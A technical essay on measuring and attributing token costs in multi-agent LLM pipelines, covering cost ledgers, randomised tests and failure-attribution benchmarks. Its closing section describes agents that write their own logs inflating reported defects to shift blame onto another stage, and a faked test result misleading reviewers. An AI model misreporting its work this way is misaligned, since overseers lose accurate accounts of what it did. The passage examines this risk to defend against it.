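| Single Haiku call | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 69.6% |

The mixed pipeline costs 58% less per call than the single Opus call, but it makes three calls and fails more often, so it costs 39% more per solved attempt.

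Even cost per solved attempt can hide a shift, because someone has to deal with the failures. The single Haiku call saves about 1.8 cents per attempt but adds 24 failures per 100 attempts. It is therefore cheaper overall only if fixing each failure costs less than about 7 cents, the price of about four seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. A second attempt by Opus might cost less than that, but something would first have to detect the failure. Unless the boundary includes the repair of failed work, a version can look better on this measure just because it spends less on attempts that fail.

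### Costs to keep apart

Replacing the all-Opus pipeline with the mixed one cut cost by 61% and time by 20%, but the share of attempts solved fell by 6.7 percentage points. According to ISO 14040, there is no scientific basis for reducing such results to a single score, because the weights are value judgments. A builder should likewise keep tokens, time, errors and risk in separate columns.

Monetary cost also needs its own column, separate from token counts. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran a small and a large model on 40 tasks. With the same instructions, the large model used 13% fewer tokens but cost 6.5 times as much.

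Risk is easy to miss in an average. If one letter in 10,000 reveals another patient's name, a test of 4,000 letters has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such letter. The builder also has to record exposure to risk, such as how many letters skipped a privacy check.

Choosing between pipelines eventually requires weighing failures against savings, but the builder can report the cost per failure at which the conclusion changes. The mixed pipeline saved about 3.6 cents per attempt compared with the all-Opus pipeline, but added 6.7 failures per 100 attempts. The shift ratio therefore exceeds 1 once a failure costs more than about 55 cents to fix. At $5 per failure, the ratio is about 9.

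### One ledger for every task

The builder can fill these columns from a ledger that records each cost with the identifier of the task it served. The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTCOST05-BP02 Implement distributed cost tracing for multi-agent workflows* recommends creating one identifier when a workflow starts and passing it through every agent call, tool call and memory operation. Each entry should also include the stage and its version, so that the builder can compare costs before and after a change.

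Later repairs need to carry the original identifier too. Suppose a batch uses 10 thousand tokens, and a complaint then leads to a repair that uses 3 thousand. The accepted batch has used 13 thousand tokens in total. If the complaint opens a new ticket with its own identifier, the ledger will show two completed tasks averaging 6.5 thousand tokens each, so a bad draft would lower the apparent cost per task.

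Some costs belong to no single agent. *FilingLoop* (2026), which tests agents on reviewing and revising company disclosures, includes the cost of shared services such as fact matching and assessment in its total, then divides that total by the number of requirements fulfilled.

The ledger records the stage where a cost was incurred, which may not be the stage that caused it. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session in which an orchestrating agent checked on a sub-agent and pulled in its full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long. Every later turn included that text, so a ledger would record much of the cost under those turns. Garg had no per-call records and could not confirm that the status checks were the session's largest cost. Even with such records, tracing a cost to its cause takes further analysis.

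### What whole-task accounts reveal

In some pipelines, much of the token use comes after the first draft. Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*, analysed 30 projects by ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents all used GPT-5. On average, code review used 59.4% of the tokens and initial coding used 8.6%. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that builds test tasks for agents from professional documents. At least 76.7% of the tasks it delivered had needed repair, and verification and repair used 34% of the tokens, compared with 28% for finding and screening the tasks.

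A checker's large share of the tokens does not prove burden shifting, since the checker in the running example uses half the tokens even at the optimum. Comparing the tokens used for checking with the quality of the work that arrives is more informative. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, put 465 agent-written pull requests through the same review-and-fix pipeline. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of code quality went with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. Typical healthy code scored 6.9 points higher than typical unhealthy code, which implies 22% to 35% fewer tokens. But the association disappeared after they adjusted for file size, so the extra tokens may come mainly from reading long files.

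Dividing work among agents has its own cost. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports overheads of 58% to 515% for four multi-agent designs, compared with a single agent. *PACE* (2026) explains part of this with a formula for the tokens each call has left for reasoning. If K agents share a budget of B tokens over T rounds, and instructions and message histories take up S tokens in all, each call has

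(B − S)/(KT)

With a budget of 20,000 tokens, a single agent that needs 1,000 for its instructions has 19,000 left. Three agents that need 2,000 each have 14,000 left, and if they talk for two rounds, that is about 2,300 for each of their six calls. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) finds that single agents match or beat teams on questions requiring several steps when both use the same number of reasoning tokens. It attributes many of the reported advantages of teams to computation that the comparisons did not count.

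In Zettl and Gosmar's pipeline, dividing the job into three roles tripled the cost. The message protocol, designed to connect agents from different developers, added only about 7 milliseconds per handoff, or 0.11% of the pipeline's running time. The larger saving would come from choosing a model for each task. Always choosing correctly between a single Opus call and a single Haiku call would have solved 94.3% of attempts at half of Opus's cost per solved attempt, though the simple router they tried solved only 71.4%. The tasks were short and self-contained, and a planner and reviewer may be more useful on longer or vaguer ones.

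Saving money in one part of a pipeline sometimes doesn't lower the total cost. Xu and Wu shortened the agents' instructions by up to 54%, but the cost per task stayed the same or rose slightly. The instructions were a small part of what the agents read, and the provider billed 95% of the input at a discount for repeated text.

### A randomised test of one stage

A builder who compares cost ledgers from before and after a change may mistake the effect of a run of harder tasks for the effect of the change. To reduce this risk, the builder can randomly assign each new task to the old or new version of one stage, leave the other stages unchanged, and record costs at every stage. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) uses a preregistered randomised trial to study shorter prompts in a working multi-agent system.

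Suppose the builder tests a cut in the drafter's budget from 4 thousand tokens to 2 thousand, with 100 batches in each group. Token use varies from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 1 thousand for the drafter and 4 thousand for the checker, and the two vary independently. The averages might be:

| Thousand tokens per batch | Old drafter | New drafter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | 4.1 | 2.0 | −2.1 |
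| Checker | 4.3 | 7.9 | +3.6 |
| Total | 8.4 | 9.9 | +1.5 |

The estimated shift ratio is 3.6/2.1, or about 1.7. The true value is 2, and the difference is noise.

To calculate a confidence interval, let S be the drafter's average saving and A the checker's average increase. If the true ratio is c, then A − cS should be zero apart from noise. The 95% interval contains every c for which

|A − cS| ≤ 1.96 × √(2(σ_C² + c²σ_D²)/n)

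where σ_D and σ_C are the standard deviations for the drafter and checker, and n is the number of batches in each group. This is Fieller's method, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes as testing one possible ratio after another and keeping those that the data do not rule out. Here the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.3. All of it is above 1, so the cut made the pipeline more expensive.

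At c = 1, A − cS is the change in the total, so as long as the local saving is real, testing whether the ratio exceeds 1 is the same as testing whether the total rose. The builder should also report the change in the total (a rise of 1.5 thousand tokens, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.6), because a ratio becomes unstable when the local saving is close to zero. Fieller's interval can then become infinitely wide (*Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*). In simulations by Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, the delta method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time with only 20 observations per group, but the denominators were not close to zero.

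For an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ in the total, each group needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

tasks, where σ is the standard deviation of the total cost per task. In the example, σ² is 1 + 16 = 17 and the true rise is 2, so each group needs about 70 batches. A cut from 4 thousand tokens to 3 thousand raises the total by only a third of a thousand, and detecting that would take about 2,400 batches per group.

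Running the same batches through both versions takes fewer batches than running different ones through each. If differences between batches account for three quarters of the variance, about 17 batches would be enough. Some noise will remain because an agent's costs vary even on the same problem. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that an agent's most expensive run on a problem generally costs about twice as much as its cheapest.

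The builder should also count batches rather than documents. In Deng and colleagues' formula for groups of equal size, if the costs of the m documents in a batch have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average cost is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent documents. With 20 documents per batch and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8, so 2,000 documents provide about as much information as 417 independent ones.

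### What can mislead the test

Netflix had evidence that capping the data rate of its videos reduced congestion when the cap applied widely. But in a test on a congested network, the capped traffic had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than the rest. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) traces this misleading result to queues that both groups shared, which let the uncapped traffic also benefit from the cap.

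Drafts from both groups may wait for the same reviewers. Suppose the average wait rises from 2 hours before the test to 5 hours during it because the new version's drafts take longer to review. Both groups wait equally long, so the test shows no difference in waiting time, even though the new version caused the 3 extra hours. Spang and colleagues suggest a switchback, in which all traffic switches between versions from one period to the next. With one-day periods, 20 days provide at most 20 observations, however many tasks each day contains. Separate reviewers for each group would also work, if the pipeline has enough reviewers.

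Some repairs arrive late, so the shift ratio depends on how long the builder follows each task. Suppose the new drafter saves 2,000 tokens per batch. In the first two weeks, the checker uses 1,500 more, so the ratio is 0.75. If complaints over the next three months lead to repairs that use another 2,500, the ratio rises to 2. The builder should follow every task for the same length of time, based on past records of when repairs arrive.

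**Stages that adapt.** Before running the mixed pipeline, Zettl and Gosmar planned to forecast its cost by applying the new prices to the token counts from the all-Opus version. The forecast was 1.02 times the cost of a single Opus call, but the actual cost was 1.27 times. Haiku used more reasoning tokens than Opus in the same roles, so the pipeline's token use rose by about a third at constant prices. Running the new version corrects that error, but people may take longer to adapt. A reviewer who receives worse drafts for months may start to approve them with less scrutiny, which would look like a fall in cost. Keeping a small share of tasks on the old version after launch gives the builder a continuing comparison.

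Averages can hide poor results on hard tasks. The mixed pipeline solved 6.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the all-Opus one overall, but the gap was 10.6 points on larger programs and zero on simple functions, where both solved every task. A stage can also improve its average by declining hard tasks. Suppose 90 easy tasks cost 6 each and 10 hard ones cost 26 each, for an average of 8. A new version does the easy tasks at 7 each and passes the hard ones to people. Its average falls to 7, although every task it still does costs more. The builder should therefore compare versions on all the tasks assigned to them, including those they declined. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a company where automated review overtook human review while the load on each remaining human reviewer roughly doubled.

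### Warning signs

A builder can look for signs of burden shifting without running an experiment, but each one also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A local score rises but final results stay flat | Another stage is absorbing the cost | The stage was never a large part of the cost |
| A later stage's share of the cost grows | It is repairing poorer work | The earlier stage became more efficient |
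| More work comes back for correction | Drafts have become worse | The checker now catches defects that users used to find |
| A stage's output becomes shorter | It is leaving out facts that the next stage needs | It has stopped padding |
| Reviewers approve work faster | They have too much to read | The work is easier to approve |
| Follow-up tickets increase | Users are reporting defects | Users like the result and want more |

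A later stage's share can grow even when the pipeline saves money. If the drafter's budget falls from 8 thousand tokens to 4 thousand, the checker's share rises from 20% to 50%, although the batch costs less. The builder can recognize this case from the ledger, which gives amounts as well as shares. To check whether shorter outputs leave out something the next stage needs, the builder can show that stage the original task again and see whether its results improve, as Bu and colleagues did when they measured the accuracy lost at handoffs. To check whether faster approvals let more defects through, a second reviewer can recheck a random sample without knowing what the first one decided. If the second reviewer finds more missed defects than before approvals sped up, the time saved in review has probably meant more work for users.

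## Tracing a cost to the stage that caused it

A ledger of token use may list 16 thousand tokens of repairs under the checker even though a cut in the drafter's budget made them necessary. A builder who relies on the ledger may replace the checker or tighten its budget, and the drafts will still have just as many defects.

Wrong answers also tend to appear some steps after the mistake that caused them. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right information. At step 16, another agent misread the table and left out *Demon Slayer*, but the failure became visible at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six. The agent to correct was the one that misread the table.

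In failure attribution, researchers look for the agent and step that caused a task to fail. They did not develop it for tasks that cost too much, so only part of it applies to burden shifting.

### Reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The labelling took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

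The researchers then gave the job to language models, which read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly picked the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the much longer logs from Magentic-One, a carefully designed system, no method identified the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

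Newer models don't solve the problem by reading the log alone. GLM-5.2, a 2026 model that Deng and colleagues tested, named the right agent 62.5% of the time and the exact step 17.9% of the time in one reading. It came within one step of the label in 46.7% of cases, but neighbouring steps in a pipeline may belong to different agents.

The larger gains came from organising the log before judging it. Deng and colleagues have the model first map which steps use the output of earlier ones, then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer, follows the handoffs backwards and leaves out most of the repeated text. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of how an error spreads and also looks for loops in which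 agents repeat themselves without progress. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network on the internal activations of a language model as it reads the log.

| Method on Who&When | Language model | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the log | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Map of dependencies | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Handoffs traced backwards | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
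| Graph of spreading errors and loops | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Trained network | Qwen3.5-27B | – | 41.6% |

Small differences between the last four rows mean little, partly because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task and Liao and colleagues did not. The first two rows are a fairer comparison. The dependency map raises exact accuracy by 35 points, but the gain falls to 10 points if a prediction within one step of the right one counts as correct, and to 3 points within three steps. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing correctly among neighbouring steps.

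Long logs are still hard to diagnose. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step in 23.6% of cases at best, while the same model found it in 1.05% when it read the log once. Their method used 22 thousand tokens per log. Checking every step in turn used 368 thousand and was right 8.3% of the time, or about 4.4 million tokens per correct diagnosis. Builders should account for this token use when deciding how many tasks to investigate.

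### Planted errors and natural ones

Trained tracers, models that learn from labelled failures, score much higher on Who&When Pro. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how the failures in Who&When Pro were made by replaying the first part of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the step where the error entered is known. Jin and colleagues' tracer finds 91.4% of these steps. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, reach 90.9% with a much simpler tracer, a linear model that weighs words and short strings of letters.

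The simple tracer found only 27.1% of the steps on TraceElephant, a benchmark of failures that arose naturally. On Who&When Pro, it was still right 86.8% of the time after Duan and colleagues masked the content words. It may therefore have learned to recognise signs of the injection more than faulty reasoning. *BLADE* (2026) reports that benchmark metadata revealed where the errors were and had to be removed.

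Duan and colleagues also tested their tracer on agent frameworks it had not seen in training. Across all the logs, it scored 49.0%, while always naming the last step would have scored 49.4%. When each framework was weighted equally, the tracer scored 55.0% and the last-step rule scored 29.1%.

The trained tracer in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast. It found 63.3% of the steps on the TracerTraj benchmark, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 32.7% without special training. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same method on TraceElephant, it found 18.8%. A builder who wants a tracer should therefore test it on natural failures from their own pipeline.

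### Planner, executor and critic

If the right answer is known, a builder can check the work after every stage. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, did this with multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem with that proposal in view, and a critic could revise the result. A stage "repairs" an answer if it turns a wrong one into a right one, and "harms" it if it does the reverse. Barrak tried three models, all now old, in eight combinations. The table shows results as percentages of all questions. The planning errors are from AGIEval, a set of exam questions:

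| Model | Wrong as planner | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.35 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 2.66 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.43 | 10.01 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 40.49 | 2.28 | 1.33 | 5.20 | 0.89 |

The repair and harm rates probably come from the AGIEval benchmark alone, although Barrak describes them as covering all the experiments. The rates match whole numbers of AGIEval questions exactly, such as 79 repairs in 789 attempts.

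The repair rates are also a misleading measure of skill, because a stage that receives few errors has few to repair. Claude often worked from GPT-4o's plans, while Gemini never did as executor. If each planner made about the same number of errors in each of its pipelines, Claude received roughly 161 wrong plans and repaired half of them, while Gemini received about 74 and repaired one in seven. Claude still did better, but by a factor of less than 4 instead of almost 8.

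Barrak concludes that the planner matters most. Both the planning errors and the rule for assigning blame support this conclusion. When all three stages are wrong, the rule assigns the blame to the planner, even though the executor and the critic each had a chance to correct the answer.

### Replaying the task with one stage changed

A log doesn't show what would have happened if one stage had done better work. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) therefore proposes a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused a failure should either change it and rerun the task, or use a method validated against such reruns.

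This is counterfactual replay, which some trainers also use to calculate rewards. To find out whether a poor draft caused the checker's high cost, the builder would:

1. Restore the pipeline to the moment before the checker received the draft, including its files, memory and tool results.
2. Replace the draft with a good one, such as one that took 4 thousand tokens to write.
3. Run the checker on the good draft several times, because its token use varies.
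4. Run the checker on the original draft the same number of times, as a control.
5. Compare the average costs.

If the checker averages 4 thousand tokens on the good draft and 16 thousand on the original, the original draft's poor quality added 12 thousand tokens. The good draft took 3 thousand more tokens to write, so the batch would have used 9 thousand fewer overall. To test the checker, the builder can run a different one on the original draft. If that one also uses about 16 thousand tokens, the first checker probably didn't cause the extra token use.

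*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to compare how well 13 models diagnose failures. It used 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop, each by an agent running on one of three small models. For each failure, a diagnosing model chose one step and a replacement action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. The score was the success rate of these runs minus that of five control runs that kept the original action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons.

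The control runs matter because an agent sometimes recovers on its own. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a control, a useless diagnosis could appear to have caused those successes. In one task, the agent had sent a customer an incorrect or incomplete email at step 43. With the email rewritten, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five control runs. Another model changed a refund at step 42 instead. All five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

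The step that other models choose is not necessarily a useful one. If Canale and Soulis had scored models on agreement with the most popular step, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of eighth. The labels in Who&When have a similar weakness because they record what experts thought a correction would do. Liao and colleagues also ask a model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning the task.

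A builder who uses a model on a provider's servers may be unable to replay a run exactly, and then has to compare averages over repeated runs. Suppose the checker's token use on the same draft has a standard deviation of 2 thousand tokens. With five runs of each draft, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.3 thousand. The builder could detect an increase of 12 thousand tokens this way, but could easily miss one of 2 thousand.

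Replay can also use more tokens than the waste it uncovers. In the example, producing the good draft and doing five runs on each draft use 104 thousand tokens, to explain 9 thousand tokens of waste. The diagnosis saves tokens overall only if the repair helps at least 12 later batches. Builders should therefore replay a sample of tasks after the ledger has shown a lasting rise in token use.

### When two stages must both fail

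Suppose the drafter puts another patient's name in a hospital letter, and the checker, which now has instructions to look for such names, misses it. Replaying the task with either a correct draft or a more careful check keeps the name from reaching the wrong person, so both mistakes meet the definition of a decisive error.

Who&When would name the drafter because its mistake came first, and so would Barrak's rule. This convention gives each failure a single correct label, which makes a benchmark easy to score, but the replays give no reason to prefer the earlier stage. A builder who gave each stage full blame would count two leaks when only one occurred. Shapley values, which *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses for steps that interact, would give each stage half the blame.

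A builder can't tell what to repair from the division of blame alone, even if it is fair. Suppose the drafter includes a wrong name in 2% of letters and the checker misses 10% of those, so 20 letters in every 10,000 go out with a wrong name. Halving either rate would prevent 10 of these errors. If that takes 200 extra tokens per letter from the drafter but only 50 from the checker, the builder should improve the checker, even though the drafter is at fault under the convention.

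Sometimes either of two mistakes would be enough to cause the failure. If the drafter writes the wrong dose and the checker then introduces a wrong date, correcting one mistake still leaves a bad letter. A replay that changes only one stage would find no cause. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by defining a correction so that the later actions also change "to ensure correctness", which means correcting the dose would count as decisive. Canale and Soulis let the same agent continue by itself, so it may repeat its second mistake. For 5 of their 62 failures, no model found a repair. Some of those may have needed two corrections, although the models may have missed the right one.

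*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the "origin", the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Two methods can therefore identify different steps and both be correct, so a builder comparing them should first check which step each is meant to find.

### Tasks that succeed at too high a cost

The benchmarks above label failed tasks, but burden shifting often results in a task that succeeds after too much work. Canale and Soulis excluded 31 runs that had reached their step limit, because changing one action can't fix inefficiency. The agent had completed the task in 26 of those runs. A study of burden shifting would need to keep such runs.

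The usual measure of an event's effect has the same gap. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), intervention methods compare a run's utility before and after removing or replacing one event, and they generally define utility as completing the goal. The checker fixes every defect whether the drafter spends 1,000 or 4,000 tokens, so replacing the poor draft doesn't change utility, and the draft's measured effect is zero.

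A benchmark for shifted cost would need more labels than a responsible agent and step. For the running example, they would be:

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Reference version for comparison | Drafter at 4 thousand tokens, total 8 thousand |
| Cost at each stage, including people | Drafter 1 thousand, checker 16 thousand |
| Stage whose change raised the total | Drafter |
| Local saving | 3 thousand |
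| Cost added elsewhere | 12 thousand, at the checker |
| Shift ratio | 4 |
| Change in the quality of the result | None |

The reference version is essential because a batch that uses 17 thousand tokens may just contain difficult documents. The benchmark should include such batches, as well as changes with a shift ratio below 1. Otherwise, a method could score well by always attributing high token use to the stage before the one where it occurs.

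Joint causes would need a cost for each combination of versions. Suppose the drafter cuts its budget from 4 thousand tokens to 1 thousand, and a new checker uses 2 thousand tokens per defect instead of 1 thousand:

| Total tokens (thousands) | Old checker | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| Old drafter | 8 | 12 |
| New drafter | 17 | 33 |

The total rises by 25 thousand tokens. The drafter's change alone adds 9 thousand and the checker's alone adds 4 thousand. The other 12 thousand appear only when both change, because the new checker uses many tokens when there are many defects. Shapley values would assign 15 thousand to the drafter and 10 thousand to the checker. The table is more useful for deciding what to repair first, because it shows that restoring the old drafter saves 21 thousand tokens and restoring the old checker saves 16 thousand.

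Researchers could create these labels by deliberately changing one stage and replaying the rest. Results on Who&When Pro suggest that planted changes may be too easy to recognise, so some cases should come from prompt or model updates that teams made in ordinary use. Scores should reflect how close a method's estimates are to the true costs, since naming the right stage is of limited use when the method estimates a shift ratio of 0.5 and the true ratio is 4.

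### When agents write the evidence

Agents often write much of the log that a diagnosis relies on. If the builder charges repair tokens to whichever stage seems responsible from the log, each agent gains by making another stage look responsible. A checker could repair 10 defects and report 16, and the builder would charge the drafter for 6 thousand tokens of work that nobody did. The checker wouldn't need to intend this, because training it on its own charges would reinforce any wording that made the draft look responsible.

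The attribution results above don't measure this risk, because the agents in the logs weren't rewarded for shifting blame. But misleading text could still affect a diagnosis. In a similar case, most of Hu and colleagues' code reviewers did worse after seeing a faked test result.

The software that runs the pipeline should therefore record inputs, outputs and token use itself, and keep agents' explanations separate from those records. Canale and Soulis took a related precaution by deleting free-text reasons from replacement actions, so that a diagnosing model couldn't slip instructions to the agent. To test a complaint about poor drafts, a builder can give a sample of them to a second checker that gains nothing from the result. If it finds 10 defects where the first checker reported 16, the builder should compare the two lists before counting the extra six against the drafter.
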